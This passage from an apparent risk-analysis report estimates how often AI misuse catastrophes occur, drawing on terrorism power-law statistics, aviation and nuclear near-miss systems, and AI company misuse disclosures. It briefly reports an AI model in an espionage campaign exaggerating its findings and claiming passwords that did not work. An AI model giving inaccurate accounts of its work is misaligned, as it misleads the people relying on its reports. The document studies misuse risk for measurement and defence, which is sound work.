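The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but AI models keep changing. AI did some of the attacking itself in 45% of the attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for 2026, up from none two years earlier. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) reports that experts blame these models for attacks in which hackers act as "AI agent babysitters". A quiet 2023 is therefore poor evidence about what attackers can do with these newer models.

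An analyst can allow for this by discounting the older years. If the rate in some earlier period was only a tenth of today's, a year of that period had a tenth of the chance of producing a catastrophe, so it counts as a tenth of a year:

effective years = sum over periods of (length of period × rate then ÷ rate now)

Suppose a model was released six months ago, and the risk was half its current level in the year before the release and a tenth of its current level in the two and a half years before that. The four years without a catastrophe are then equivalent to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 years at the current risk, and the upper limit rises from 0.75 to 2.4 catastrophes a year. If the years before the release are irrelevant to the current risk, only the last six months count, and the limit is 6 a year.

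Growth in use has a similar effect. If half of all chatbot conversations so far took place in the past year, the four years provide only as much evidence as two years at the present level of use, even if the risk per conversation never changed.

The most recent months are also the least reliable part of the record. A group that began planning an attack when a model came out may not be ready six months later. The Zürich knife attack took 715 days to enter the AI Incident Database, so a disaster from last spring could still turn out to have involved a chatbot.

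The older years still deserve some weight, however. Better models do not change how many people want to commit mass murder, and they do not supply a laboratory. Where a shortage of willing attackers or of laboratories is the main obstacle, the risk has probably risen more slowly than the models have improved, so 2023 deserves more weight. It deserves very little for cyberattacks, which an AI agent can carry out from start to finish. The right discount depends on what the models can do, so the analyst needs evidence from outside the incident record to set it.

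### Chance and recording error in frequent harms

Chance is a much smaller problem for frequent harms. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks for 2025. In a Poisson process, a count typically varies by the square root of its expected value, or about 9 here, so a year with 70 or 90 attacks would be unremarkable. If the list recorded 160 attacks the following year, the increase of 80 would be about five times the typical variation in the difference between two such years (the square root of 80 + 160, or about 15). Chance would produce a rise that large less than once in a million times.

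Real entries are less independent than this, because one disclosure can add several attacks at once. If every entry arrived in a batch of five, the doubling would happen by chance about 1% of the time, which is still unlikely enough for most purposes.

Collecting more data does not remove the remaining uncertainty about what share of attacks is recorded. Chance variation is about 11% of a count of 80 and 3% of a count of 1,000, but if the share recorded doubles, either count will double even if the number of attacks stays the same. A large count can therefore give a precise but badly wrong answer.

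For catastrophes, chance is the bigger problem because there are too few events for it to average out. If the true rate doubled from one every 50 years to one every 25, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would fall only from 92% to 85%, so the record would very probably look the same.

### How much reassurance a clean record gives

People who doubt that AI misuse is a serious danger can fairly count four years without a catastrophe as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on which two catastrophe rates are compared. If four years without a catastrophe has a 92% probability under one rate and 2% under the other, the record favours the first by about 50 to 1 (using the unrounded figures).

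Someone in late 2022 might have given equal odds to two views, one that chatbots would make catastrophes easy and lead to about one a year, and the other that there would be one every 50 years. After four years without a catastrophe, that person should give the first view only about a 2% chance. This is strong evidence against the expectation that the models of 2022 and 2023 would put mass killing within reach of any angry person with a laptop. The record is a fairly good test of those models because a great many people have had access to them for years.

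The same record is much weaker evidence about a new model. Suppose a model was released six months ago and the earlier years don't count as evidence about it. Six months without a catastrophe would then lower the probability that the model makes catastrophes easy only from 50% to 38%. At that stage, test results on what the model can help an attacker do may well deserve more weight than the clean record.

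The record also cannot distinguish one low rate from another. Four years without a catastrophe are only 1.04 times as likely if the average rate is one a century as if it is one every 50 years. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now put the odds at 51 to 49 in favour of the lower one. If each catastrophe costs $10 billion, the higher rate means $100 million more in expected damage each year.

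## Estimating rare large attacks from frequent small ones

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how often catastrophes happen, so analysts look for more information in smaller events. Seismologists and insurers fit a curve to the sizes of recorded earthquakes and floods, then extend it to sizes that are very rare. Clauset and Woodard did the same with terrorism. From the record of smaller attacks, they estimated an 11–35% chance that at least one attack as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York would occur between 1968 and 2007. The method could work for AI misuse only if small and large events have the same causes.

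### What alpha determines

The usual curve is a power law. Above some minimum size, it gives the chance that an event is at least as large as x:

chance of size x or more = (x ÷ minimum size)^(1 − alpha)

Alpha sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. At 2.4, roughly the value for terrorism, attacks that kill at least 200 people are 38% as common as attacks that kill at least 100, and the same ratio holds between 2,000 and 1,000. Human heights don't follow a power law. If Americans' heights did, with about the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, according to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007).

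The table applies the formulas in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* to attacks that kill at least ten people.

| Alpha | Attacks that kill 100 or more | True average deaths | Share of deaths from the deadliest 1% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.3% | 17 | 6% | Finite |
| 2.4 | 4% | 35 | 27% | Infinite |
| 2.1 | 8% | 110 | 66% | Infinite |
| 1.8 | 16% | Infinite | Undefined | Infinite |

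The variance, which measures how widely sizes spread around their average, is infinite when alpha is 3 or less, and the average is also infinite when alpha is 2 or less. Any real list of attacks still has a finite average, but with an alpha of 2 or less, that average never stabilizes as the list grows, because a huge attack eventually changes it. When alpha is between 2 and 3, the average stabilizes slowly, and the usual margins of error don't apply.

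A short record will often make the average look too low. If alpha is 2.4, the true average is 35 deaths per attack, and one attack in 20 kills more than 85 people. A record of 20 attacks has a 36% chance of including none that large, and such a record typically averages about 21 deaths per attack. Replacing one of those 20 attacks with one as deadly as 9/11 would raise the average to about 158.

Plain averages can also understate the death toll of wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimated the average toll from a fitted curve and, when the data included smaller conflicts, found it was almost three times the plain average of the recorded wars. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends estimating the tail exponent, alpha, instead of averaging directly, because alpha varies less from sample to sample. If losses from AI misuse are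 fat-tailed, figures such as IBM's average of $6 million for an AI-enabled breach may be too low.

### The chance of an attack the size of 9/11

Clauset and colleagues used a database of terrorism kept by the RAND Corporation and a memorial institute in Oklahoma City. By June 2006 it listed 9,101 deadly attacks, which killed 4.35 people on average. The standard deviation was more than seven times as large, a sign that a few attacks dominated the total. For attacks that killed at least 12 people, a power law with an alpha of 2.38 fitted the data well. News-based databases tend to leave out small attacks, but this hardly affects a curve fitted only to large ones.

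Clauset and Woodard extended this work to the end of 2007, when the database had 13,274 deadly attacks. They put alpha at 2.4 for attacks with at least ten deaths, of which there were 994. The database gives 2,749 deaths for the attack on New York, so a simple version of their estimate takes three lines:

chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 = (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385

expected number among 994 attacks = 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38

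chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32%

The last line uses the same Poisson formula as the rule of three. Small changes in alpha make a large difference to the result.

| Alpha | Expected attacks with at least 2,749 deaths | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 20% |

Alpha values of 2.3 and 2.5 are also just about compatible with the data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error of alpha as roughly (alpha − 1) ÷ √n, where n is the number of events in the tail. For 994 attacks that is 0.044, so both values are a little more than two standard errors from the best estimate. Nearly a thousand large attacks therefore leave the answer uncertain by a factor of more than two, even if the power law is exactly right.

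To allow for this uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, a way of simulating how different the record might have been:

1. They removed 9/11 from the list, because they wanted to know how likely it looked from all the other attacks.
2. A computer drew attacks at random from the list until it had a new list of the same length. It could draw an attack more than once, so some appeared several times and others not at all.
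3. The computer tried different starting points for the tail, fitted alpha for each, and kept the one where the curve lay closest to the data.
4. It counted the attacks in that tail and calculated the chance that at least one would kill 2,749 people or more.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 ten thousand times. The average result was the estimate, and the middle 90% of results gave the range.

They also ran a version in which the tail always started at ten deaths, and tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal. Both eventually fall faster than a power law but can look very similar to one over the attack sizes that have occurred.

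| Curve | Chance of at least one attack the size of 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail from a fitted starting point | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, tail from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, tail from 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, tail from 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, although it killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the data. When they repeated the power-law estimate with the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), the estimated chance of an attack at least that large rose to 53%, with a range of 12–85%. The GTD defines terrorism more broadly and includes a massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda that the other database leaves out.

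### How much depends on the curve

Clauset and Woodard could not determine from statistical tests which of the three curves was right. The journal printed six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, and several tried curves that fall even faster.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. Their estimate fell sharply as they restricted the data to larger attacks.

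| Attacks used | Number | Chance of an attack the size of 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | Almost 0% |

They thought a threshold of ten was too low for their curve. Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with bombings, which had the highest estimated chance of any weapon type, at 37%. A single power law fitted the mid-sized bombings well but fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest poorly. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. The evidence for the bend was weak because only 43 bombings lay beyond it.

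The curve must eventually fall faster than a power law, because no attack can kill more people than are within its reach. Schoenberg (2013) suggested a tapered curve like those seismologists use for earthquakes, and thought it might make 9/11 an outlier after all. But as *Dragon-kings* (2012) points out, researchers often cannot distinguish a tapered curve from a pure power law even with a large dataset, because the two differ mainly among the largest events, where there are hardly any data.

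The published ranges may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which they knew the true answer. In two of their six set-ups, ranges that should have contained that answer 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can easily fit noise when few attacks remain. They also preferred the power law because it was the only candidate with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. The point about noise is a good objection to an estimate based on 33 attacks, but the second argument is weaker because they accept that nobody has settled which explanation, if any, is right.

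Another problem with the near-zero estimate is that it leaves out 9/11. That makes sense for testing whether the attack was surprising, but a forecaster has to include it, and a curve that made it almost impossible then looks much less believable. Still, competent statisticians used the same database, which covers forty years of attacks, and got estimates ranging from almost 0% to 35%, and no list of AI misuse has nearly that much data.

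### The forecasts for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard put 9/11 back into the data when they forecast the chance of another attack that size in the decade from 2012. They had to assume how many deadly attacks there would be, which was hard to predict from recent years because the yearly number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. They therefore used three scenarios for the number of attacks.

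| Curve | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The estimate depends more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. Mohler modelled the number of attacks separately, using data from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), and expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least ten deaths over the decade. The middle scenario implies about 1,650, so Mohler judged it the most likely of the three.

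At least one year was far more violent than the middle scenario. The GTD recorded more than 16,800 attacks in 2014 (Miller 2015, *Overview*). About half of the attacks in 2013 killed nobody (Goepner 2014). If the same was true in 2014, roughly 8,400 attacks that year were deadly, which is much closer to the scenario with 10,000 a year.

That year also allows a test of the curve. In the older data, about 8.3% of deadly attacks killed at least ten people, which would mean about 700 such attacks in 2014. With an alpha of 2.4, about 71 of them should have killed more than 50 people and 27 more than 100. Zenko's *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism* gives the actual GTD counts as 82 and 28. The predictions are very close for a curve fitted to earlier decades in a different database, though partly by luck. Security Magazine's *Report Finds 35% Rise in Global Terror Attacks in 2014* says the US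 State Department counted only about 13,500 attacks that year, and starting from that number gives predictions of 57 and 22.

Whether an attack the size of 9/11 occurred in the decade depends on what counts as one attack. In June 2014, Islamic State murdered about 1,700 Iraqi cadets near Camp Speicher. In the middle scenario, the power law implies about 1.2 attacks at least that large. Two months later, the group attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority living around Mount Sinjar in northern Iraq. In *Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population*, Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues (2017) estimated the toll by surveying displaced households. *The mental health and well-being of internally displaced female Yazidis* reports that 9,900 people were killed or kidnapped. If the whole assault was one attack, its death toll may have exceeded that of 9/11.

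The database that Clauset and Woodard used defines an attack as one target in one place on one day, so it would count this one as several events, just as it lists 9/11 as three. By that rule, the decade had no attack with 2,749 deaths. That result is almost equally compatible with forecasts of 4% and 46%. It would be strong evidence only against the 94% forecast, and only if there had been 10,000 deadly attacks every year.

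The forecasts also assume that the process is stationary, meaning the chance of each size of attack stays the same over time. Gill (2013) objected that terrorism has had distinct eras, with home-grown groups fading in Western Europe while violence grew in India and the former Soviet bloc. White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger. None had occurred by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

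### Whether small and large attacks share one process

Clauset and Woodard's method treats 9/11 as an unusually large draw from the process that also produces attacks with ten deaths. If that is right, a count of small attacks is useful evidence about large ones:

expected large attacks = number of attacks × share of attacks that are large

Twice as many attacks would then mean twice as many large ones. Their data give this some support. The yearly number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, but the share that killed at least ten people showed no lasting change. The 2014 figures also fit this pattern. In contrast, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had earlier found that small attacks had become more frequent while the most severe had not. However, their cut-off for "severe" rose over the period, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

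A shared process also needs a plausible cause, and there are at least two candidates. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, describes terrorist cells that join together and break apart, which leads to an alpha of 2.5. The earlier study with Young and Gleditsch has a simpler model based on planning. The longer a group plans, the more people its attack could kill, and the more chances the police have to stop it. If the potential death toll grows at a constant percentage rate and the risk of being stopped is constant too, the attacks that get through follow a power law:

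alpha = 1 + (rate at which plots are stopped ÷ rate at which their potential size grows)

In this model, small attacks are plots that people carried out early. An alpha of 2.4 means that 62% of the remaining plots fail each time the potential death toll doubles.

Reich and Porter doubted that smaller attacks can be used to estimate the risk of the largest ones. Most heavy rain in the southern United States comes from ordinary thunderstorms, but the most extreme rain mostly comes from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms are a poor guide to it. "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?" they asked. The 2014 check can't settle this, because it mostly covers attacks that killed between 50 and a few hundred people. Hijacking four airliners took years of preparation, and it's not obvious that a roadside bombing is a smaller version of the same kind of attack.

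There are hardly any small chemical or biological attacks to extrapolate from. Among 10,878 attacks of all kinds, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found 19 chemical or biological ones that had killed or injured anyone. The sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for 96% of the casualties recorded for those 19, and the figure recorded for it is too high. For deaths and injuries combined, Clauset and his colleagues estimated a power-law exponent, alpha, of 1.5, give or take 0.2. The chance that an attack causes at least 2,749 casualties is 0.4% if alpha is 1.7 and 9% if it is 1.3.

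Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a chemical or biological attack with 2,749 deaths at 2.3% for the whole period from 1968 to 2007, compared with 37% for explosives. They explain that chemical and biological attacks "are rare at all sizes", which outweighs the fat tail. The estimate reflects how hard these weapons were to make and use in those years. If a future AI model removed some of that difficulty, we could learn almost nothing about the new risk from 19 old attacks.

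### Fraud, hacking and violence

For AI misuse, the most useful test is whether a small event could have become a catastrophe if the attacker had tried harder or been luckier. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Fraud counts don't help estimate the risk of mass deaths, because someone who clones a voice to steal money doesn't come closer to killing 50 people by getting better at it. More skill does bring in more money, so the sizes of frauds could help estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss. But a thousand separate frauds of $1 million each are not a single billion-dollar incident, so a rise in deepfake scams is only weak evidence even about a financial catastrophe.

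Estimating large attacks from small ones works better for hacking, at least when the harm is measured in money. An intruder who breaks into one computer can spread through the network until somebody notices, much as a terrorist group keeps planning until the police step in. A $2 million intrusion and a $2 billion one could plausibly come from the same process. Even so, an estimate of how often the largest attacks occur would be very uncertain. Suppose that AI-enabled attacks cause at least $1 million in damage 100 times a year and that the amounts follow a power law.

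| Alpha | Expected billion-dollar attacks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2.2 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

With 100 attacks and a best estimate of 2.0 for alpha, the standard error is 0.1, so all three rows would be compatible with a year of data. An analyst would also need to know what each attack cost. The link to deaths is weaker because killing people requires an attack on something like a hospital or a power grid, and usually a different motive, rather than just a larger theft of customer records.

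This kind of estimate best suits shootings and bombings planned with a chatbot, because their weapons and motives are mostly the same as in earlier attacks. If the power law holds, about one deadly attack in 120 in the older terrorism data killed more than 50 people. Tech Against Terrorism has found 30 or so AI-assisted cases. Even if all of them had been deadly, the expected number with more than 50 deaths would be only about 0.25, with a 78% chance of none. So if the same process produces AI-assisted attacks and the older ones, it is unsurprising that no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, but one should be expected eventually if such cases become several times more common.

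### What a new model does to the curve

A new AI model could change the number of attacks, their sizes, or both. If it helped people carry out more attacks of every size, a good count of small attacks would show the increase. If it mainly helped attackers plan larger attacks, it would change alpha instead, and the count might stay almost the same.

Suppose that, in the planning model, AI makes the potential death toll of a plot grow 20% faster while the police stop plots at the same rate as before. Alpha then falls from 2.4 to about 2.17. Among 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, the expected number at least as deadly as 9/11 rises from 0.38 to 1.4. The chance of at least one such attack rises from 32% to 76%. If the police also used AI and stopped plots 20% faster, alpha would return to 2.4.

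Detecting such a change from the attacks themselves would take a long time. The standard error formula implies that an analyst would need data on roughly 150 attacks since the model's release, each with at least ten deaths, to clearly distinguish an alpha of 2.17 from the old value. By then, about 22 of those attacks would have killed more than 50 people.

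## Near misses and the misuse that AI companies block

Industries in which disasters are rare can't rely on learning only from disasters, so they also study near misses, which are much more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Aviation and nuclear power record near misses systematically but use them in different ways. AI companies have a similar kind of record in the misuse they detect and block.

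### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2021). An incident on a United Airlines flight two months earlier had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

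The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the FAA, which could punish the people who wrote them. NASA, which has no power over airlines, took over the programme in 1976, and its staff remove identifying details from the reports. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violation within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years.

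By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. One alert that year concerned confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. A single report can be enough for a repair like this, without a count of how many other pilots made the same mistake.

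The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. NASA received about 400 a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold rise while flying became much safer. Reports also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA warns that the reports should not generally be used to determine trends, because people differ in whether they know about the system and how serious they think an event must be before they report it. It recommends using them to find hazards and the precursors of accidents.

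### How the nuclear regulator weighs near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each near miss a probability through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It set up the programme after a review committee recommended in 1978 that it use operating data more, and after a reactor core was damaged at Three Mile Island the following year.

In 1996, for example, a transformer shorted out during a storm and cut the Catawba plant off from outside power. A circuit breaker on one of the emergency generators then failed to close, and operators needed 2 hours and 25 minutes to fix it. Analysts take failures like these as given and use a computer model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. The result is the conditional core damage probability:

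conditional core damage probability = chance of core damage, given what has already gone wrong

For the Catawba event, the chance of core damage was 2 in 1,000. If safety equipment was broken but nothing else happened, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A generator that was broken for nine months therefore counts for more than one that was broken for three. Events generally count as precursors if the result is at least one in a million, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

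Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of core-damage accidents from a set of near misses. The figures in this table are invented.

| Chance that the event would have led to core damage | Events in year 1 | Events in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 20 |
| **Number of precursors** | **10** | **20** |
| **Expected accidents** | **0.0127** | **0.0020** |

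The expected number of accidents in the first year is 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.0007, or 0.0127. One event accounts for 79% of it, and the seven least serious events together account for 6%. In the second year, the number of precursors doubles but the expected number of accidents falls by 84%. Someone who only counted precursors would think the plants had become twice as dangerous.

The real figures are just as uneven. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average risk of the other 72.

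The NRC's list of its most serious precursors since 1969 allows a rough check on the method. It contains more than fifty events with at least a 1 in 1,000 probability of core damage, and leaves out Three Mile Island because the core there was damaged. The probabilities add up to about 1.1 expected accidents, and one happened, at Three Mile Island. Two events make up about two-thirds of the sum. At Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that the NRC estimates had a 40% chance of damaging the core. It estimates 30% for an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978. One accident is a weak test, since it is compatible with an expected number from about 0.05 to 4.7. But the sum is at least about the right size, and a count of fifty near misses alone would not give an estimate of how many accidents to expect.

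The accuracy of the weights depends on the plant models. Most of these models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though a fire tops the list, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. The counts also depend on screening rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually dropped failures that left a backup working, and the NRC now thinks its precursor counts for those years are too low.

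The programme also excludes security-related reports, so it estimates the risk from equipment failures, human errors and storms, but not from people who want to damage a reactor.

### Heinrich's ratio

Near misses would be easier to use if there were always the same number of them for each disaster. Around 1930, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid. If the ratio were fixed, a factory that had 600 accidents without injury could expect two that caused major injuries, and halving the number of small accidents would also halve the number of large ones.

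Later figures don't support a fixed ratio. Heinrich's numbers work out to ten harmless accidents for each one that injured somebody. The hospital study that Wei and Heim cite works out to between four and five, while another estimate they cite is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Some of the difference must come from definitions, because a hospital that counts every late dose of medicine will record more near misses than one that counts only wrong drugs. A ratio that depends so much on what people choose to record can't be used to predict disasters.

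Small and large accidents can also have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Most workplace injuries involve things like falls and strained backs, and a company can prevent many of these without reducing the chance that somebody will overfill a tower with flammable liquid.

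A near miss is informative about a disaster if some of the protections against that disaster failed. The United Airlines incident was a good warning because another crew could make the same mistake at the same airport. An intruder whom a company catches inside a hospital's network has already got past many of the defences that would have to fail in a billion-dollar attack. A blocked romance scam is little guide to the risk of a biological weapon, because the scammer has not overcome any of the obstacles to building one.

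### What AI companies count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on people who misuse their models, but they count different things. OpenAI counts networks, or groups of accounts that appear to work together. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 of them since February 2024. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and, separately, describes selected cases. In one case from August 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. For a January 2025 report, Google's analysts started with government-backed hackers they already tracked and looked at how those hackers used its Gemini model. They found users linked to more than 20 countries.

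These figures can't be added up or compared, because one network may have two accounts or two thousand. Google's method finds misuse by hackers Google already knows about, so it would miss a newcomer. Companies also choose which case studies to publish, and they have good reasons to pick cases that are new, dramatic or a credit to their investigators. Such cases show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how common it is.

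The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much an incident count depends on the unit counted. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, banned accounts as it identified them, and investigated for about ten days. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, so the campaign was a near miss for most of its targets. An analyst could therefore count one campaign, about 30 attempts or a handful of successful intrusions.

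A nuclear analyst would then ask which remaining obstacles kept this campaign from becoming a catastrophe. Anthropic reported one obstacle. The model sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. That protection is unlikely to last. A more reliable model would remove it and make the same campaign a more serious near miss, even if the attackers were no more skilled.

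Nobody has published weights for blocked misuse, but an invented example shows how much they could matter. Suppose a company closes a million accounts for spam and petty fraud, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe (a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage). It also closes one account belonging to a capable group with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The million accounts and the single account contribute equally to the expected number of catastrophes. If the company stopped catching spammers, its published total would fall by 99.9999%, but it would still block half of the catastrophic risk it blocked before.

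The weights would be much harder to estimate than those for a reactor. Engineers know which pumps and generators a plant has and how often they fail. An AI company usually doesn't know who a user is, what equipment they own or whether they would have gone through with the attack. Tests can help estimate the weights by showing what a model could help an attacker do, but they don't provide this information about the user.

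### Why company figures change

A company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance paper mentioned earlier, calls this detection-investment bias, and its data show how hard the bias is to remove. The paper compares OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of messages sent to ChatGPT. The moderation total combines complaints received under an EU law, action OpenAI took on its own initiative, and reports of child abuse material. Between 2024 and 2025, this total grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12%.

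Despite that small fall, the true number of violations could have risen or fallen a lot. The table shows the true change under three invented changes in the share of violations detected, assuming that the moderation figures represent violations that OpenAI detected.

| Change in the share of violations detected | Growth in actual violations | Change in violations per message |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by half | 3.4-fold | −41% |
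| Stayed the same | 5.1-fold | −12% |
| Fell by a third | 7.7-fold | +32% |

Changes to rules and products can also affect the counts. OpenAI once removed a feature that had let people make shared chats easy to find, and took down the existing links in bulk. The insurance team excluded these removals because they would have made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. Including them might have made the following year look like a great improvement.

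The team's main result uses a broader index of AI incidents from 2023 to 2025, which averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. The team recalculated this ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it fell in all but one case.

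The exception was the version without the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left company disclosures as the only incident data. Its incident index rose to about 146 times its 2023 level, compared with 3.8 times in the full version. Much of that jump is an artefact, because the companies published few figures for 2023. Even so, the company figures alone don't support the team's conclusion, and the other two sources have problems that repeating the calculation can't fix. The team suspects that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, which would make AI look safer per use than it is.

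It also argues that better detection by companies biases the result toward caution, because it inflates the number of incidents. That is true of the companies' part of the index, but the index mixes harm that happened with harm that companies prevented. If a company blocks twice as many attacks and the same number succeed, the index goes up even though nobody is worse off.

Publication is mostly voluntary, so a change in policy can suddenly change the record. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months on the day it introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by AI agents themselves, rather than misuse by people. A company could also publish fewer cases of misuse because its lawyers had become more nervous, and outsiders could not tell this from a real decline.

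If a company's safeguards drive criminals to downloaded models, which the company can't monitor, its count of misuse will fall, but the criminals may do just as much harm as before.

Public databases do little to fill these gaps, because few of their cases come from companies' own monitoring. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found that organisations had detected only 24 (5%) of 480 public incidents of all kinds through internal monitoring. It notes that the database probably misses many problems that organisations found and fixed before anyone else knew. Outsiders therefore mostly see the failures that companies did not catch, plus a few blocked cases that companies chose to describe.

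### Choices in designing a reporting system

A shared reporting system could make these records more useful. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries, including aviation, rail and nuclear power, and identified seven choices that designers of such a system must make. Their framework covers AI harms in general, and the last column applies it to misuse that companies have blocked.

| Choice | Options | What might suit blocked misuse |
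|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from events, or holding someone responsible | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to a government body or another organisation | AI companies, to a body that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security together |
| How far events must go | Hazards, situations in which harm is possible, near misses or actual harm | Near misses, with a note of how far each one got |
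| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary at first |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audits or regulatory action | Prompt sharing with other companies, and totals for the public |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems both promote learning and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. Industries tend to have compulsory reporting for serious harm and voluntary reporting for near misses. AI law has begun with compulsory reporting and mostly leaves out foiled misuse.

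Compulsory reporting can work, but companies will exploit unclear rules. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. A duty to report "serious attempts" at AI misuse would give companies a similar way to avoid reporting.

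Aviation's voluntary system is the usual model, but it has been hard to copy. American railways set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. But only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a system for them would need far fewer members than one for railways.

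Misuse also changes who does the reporting. In aviation, the pilot who made the mistake can explain it and receives some protection in return. An attacker will not file a report, and the FAA's rules exclude deliberate violations and crimes from protection. The AI company has to report instead, and it knows only about the attacks it detected. It also has more reason to report attacks it stopped than attacks it missed, even though reports of missed attacks would be more useful to other companies.

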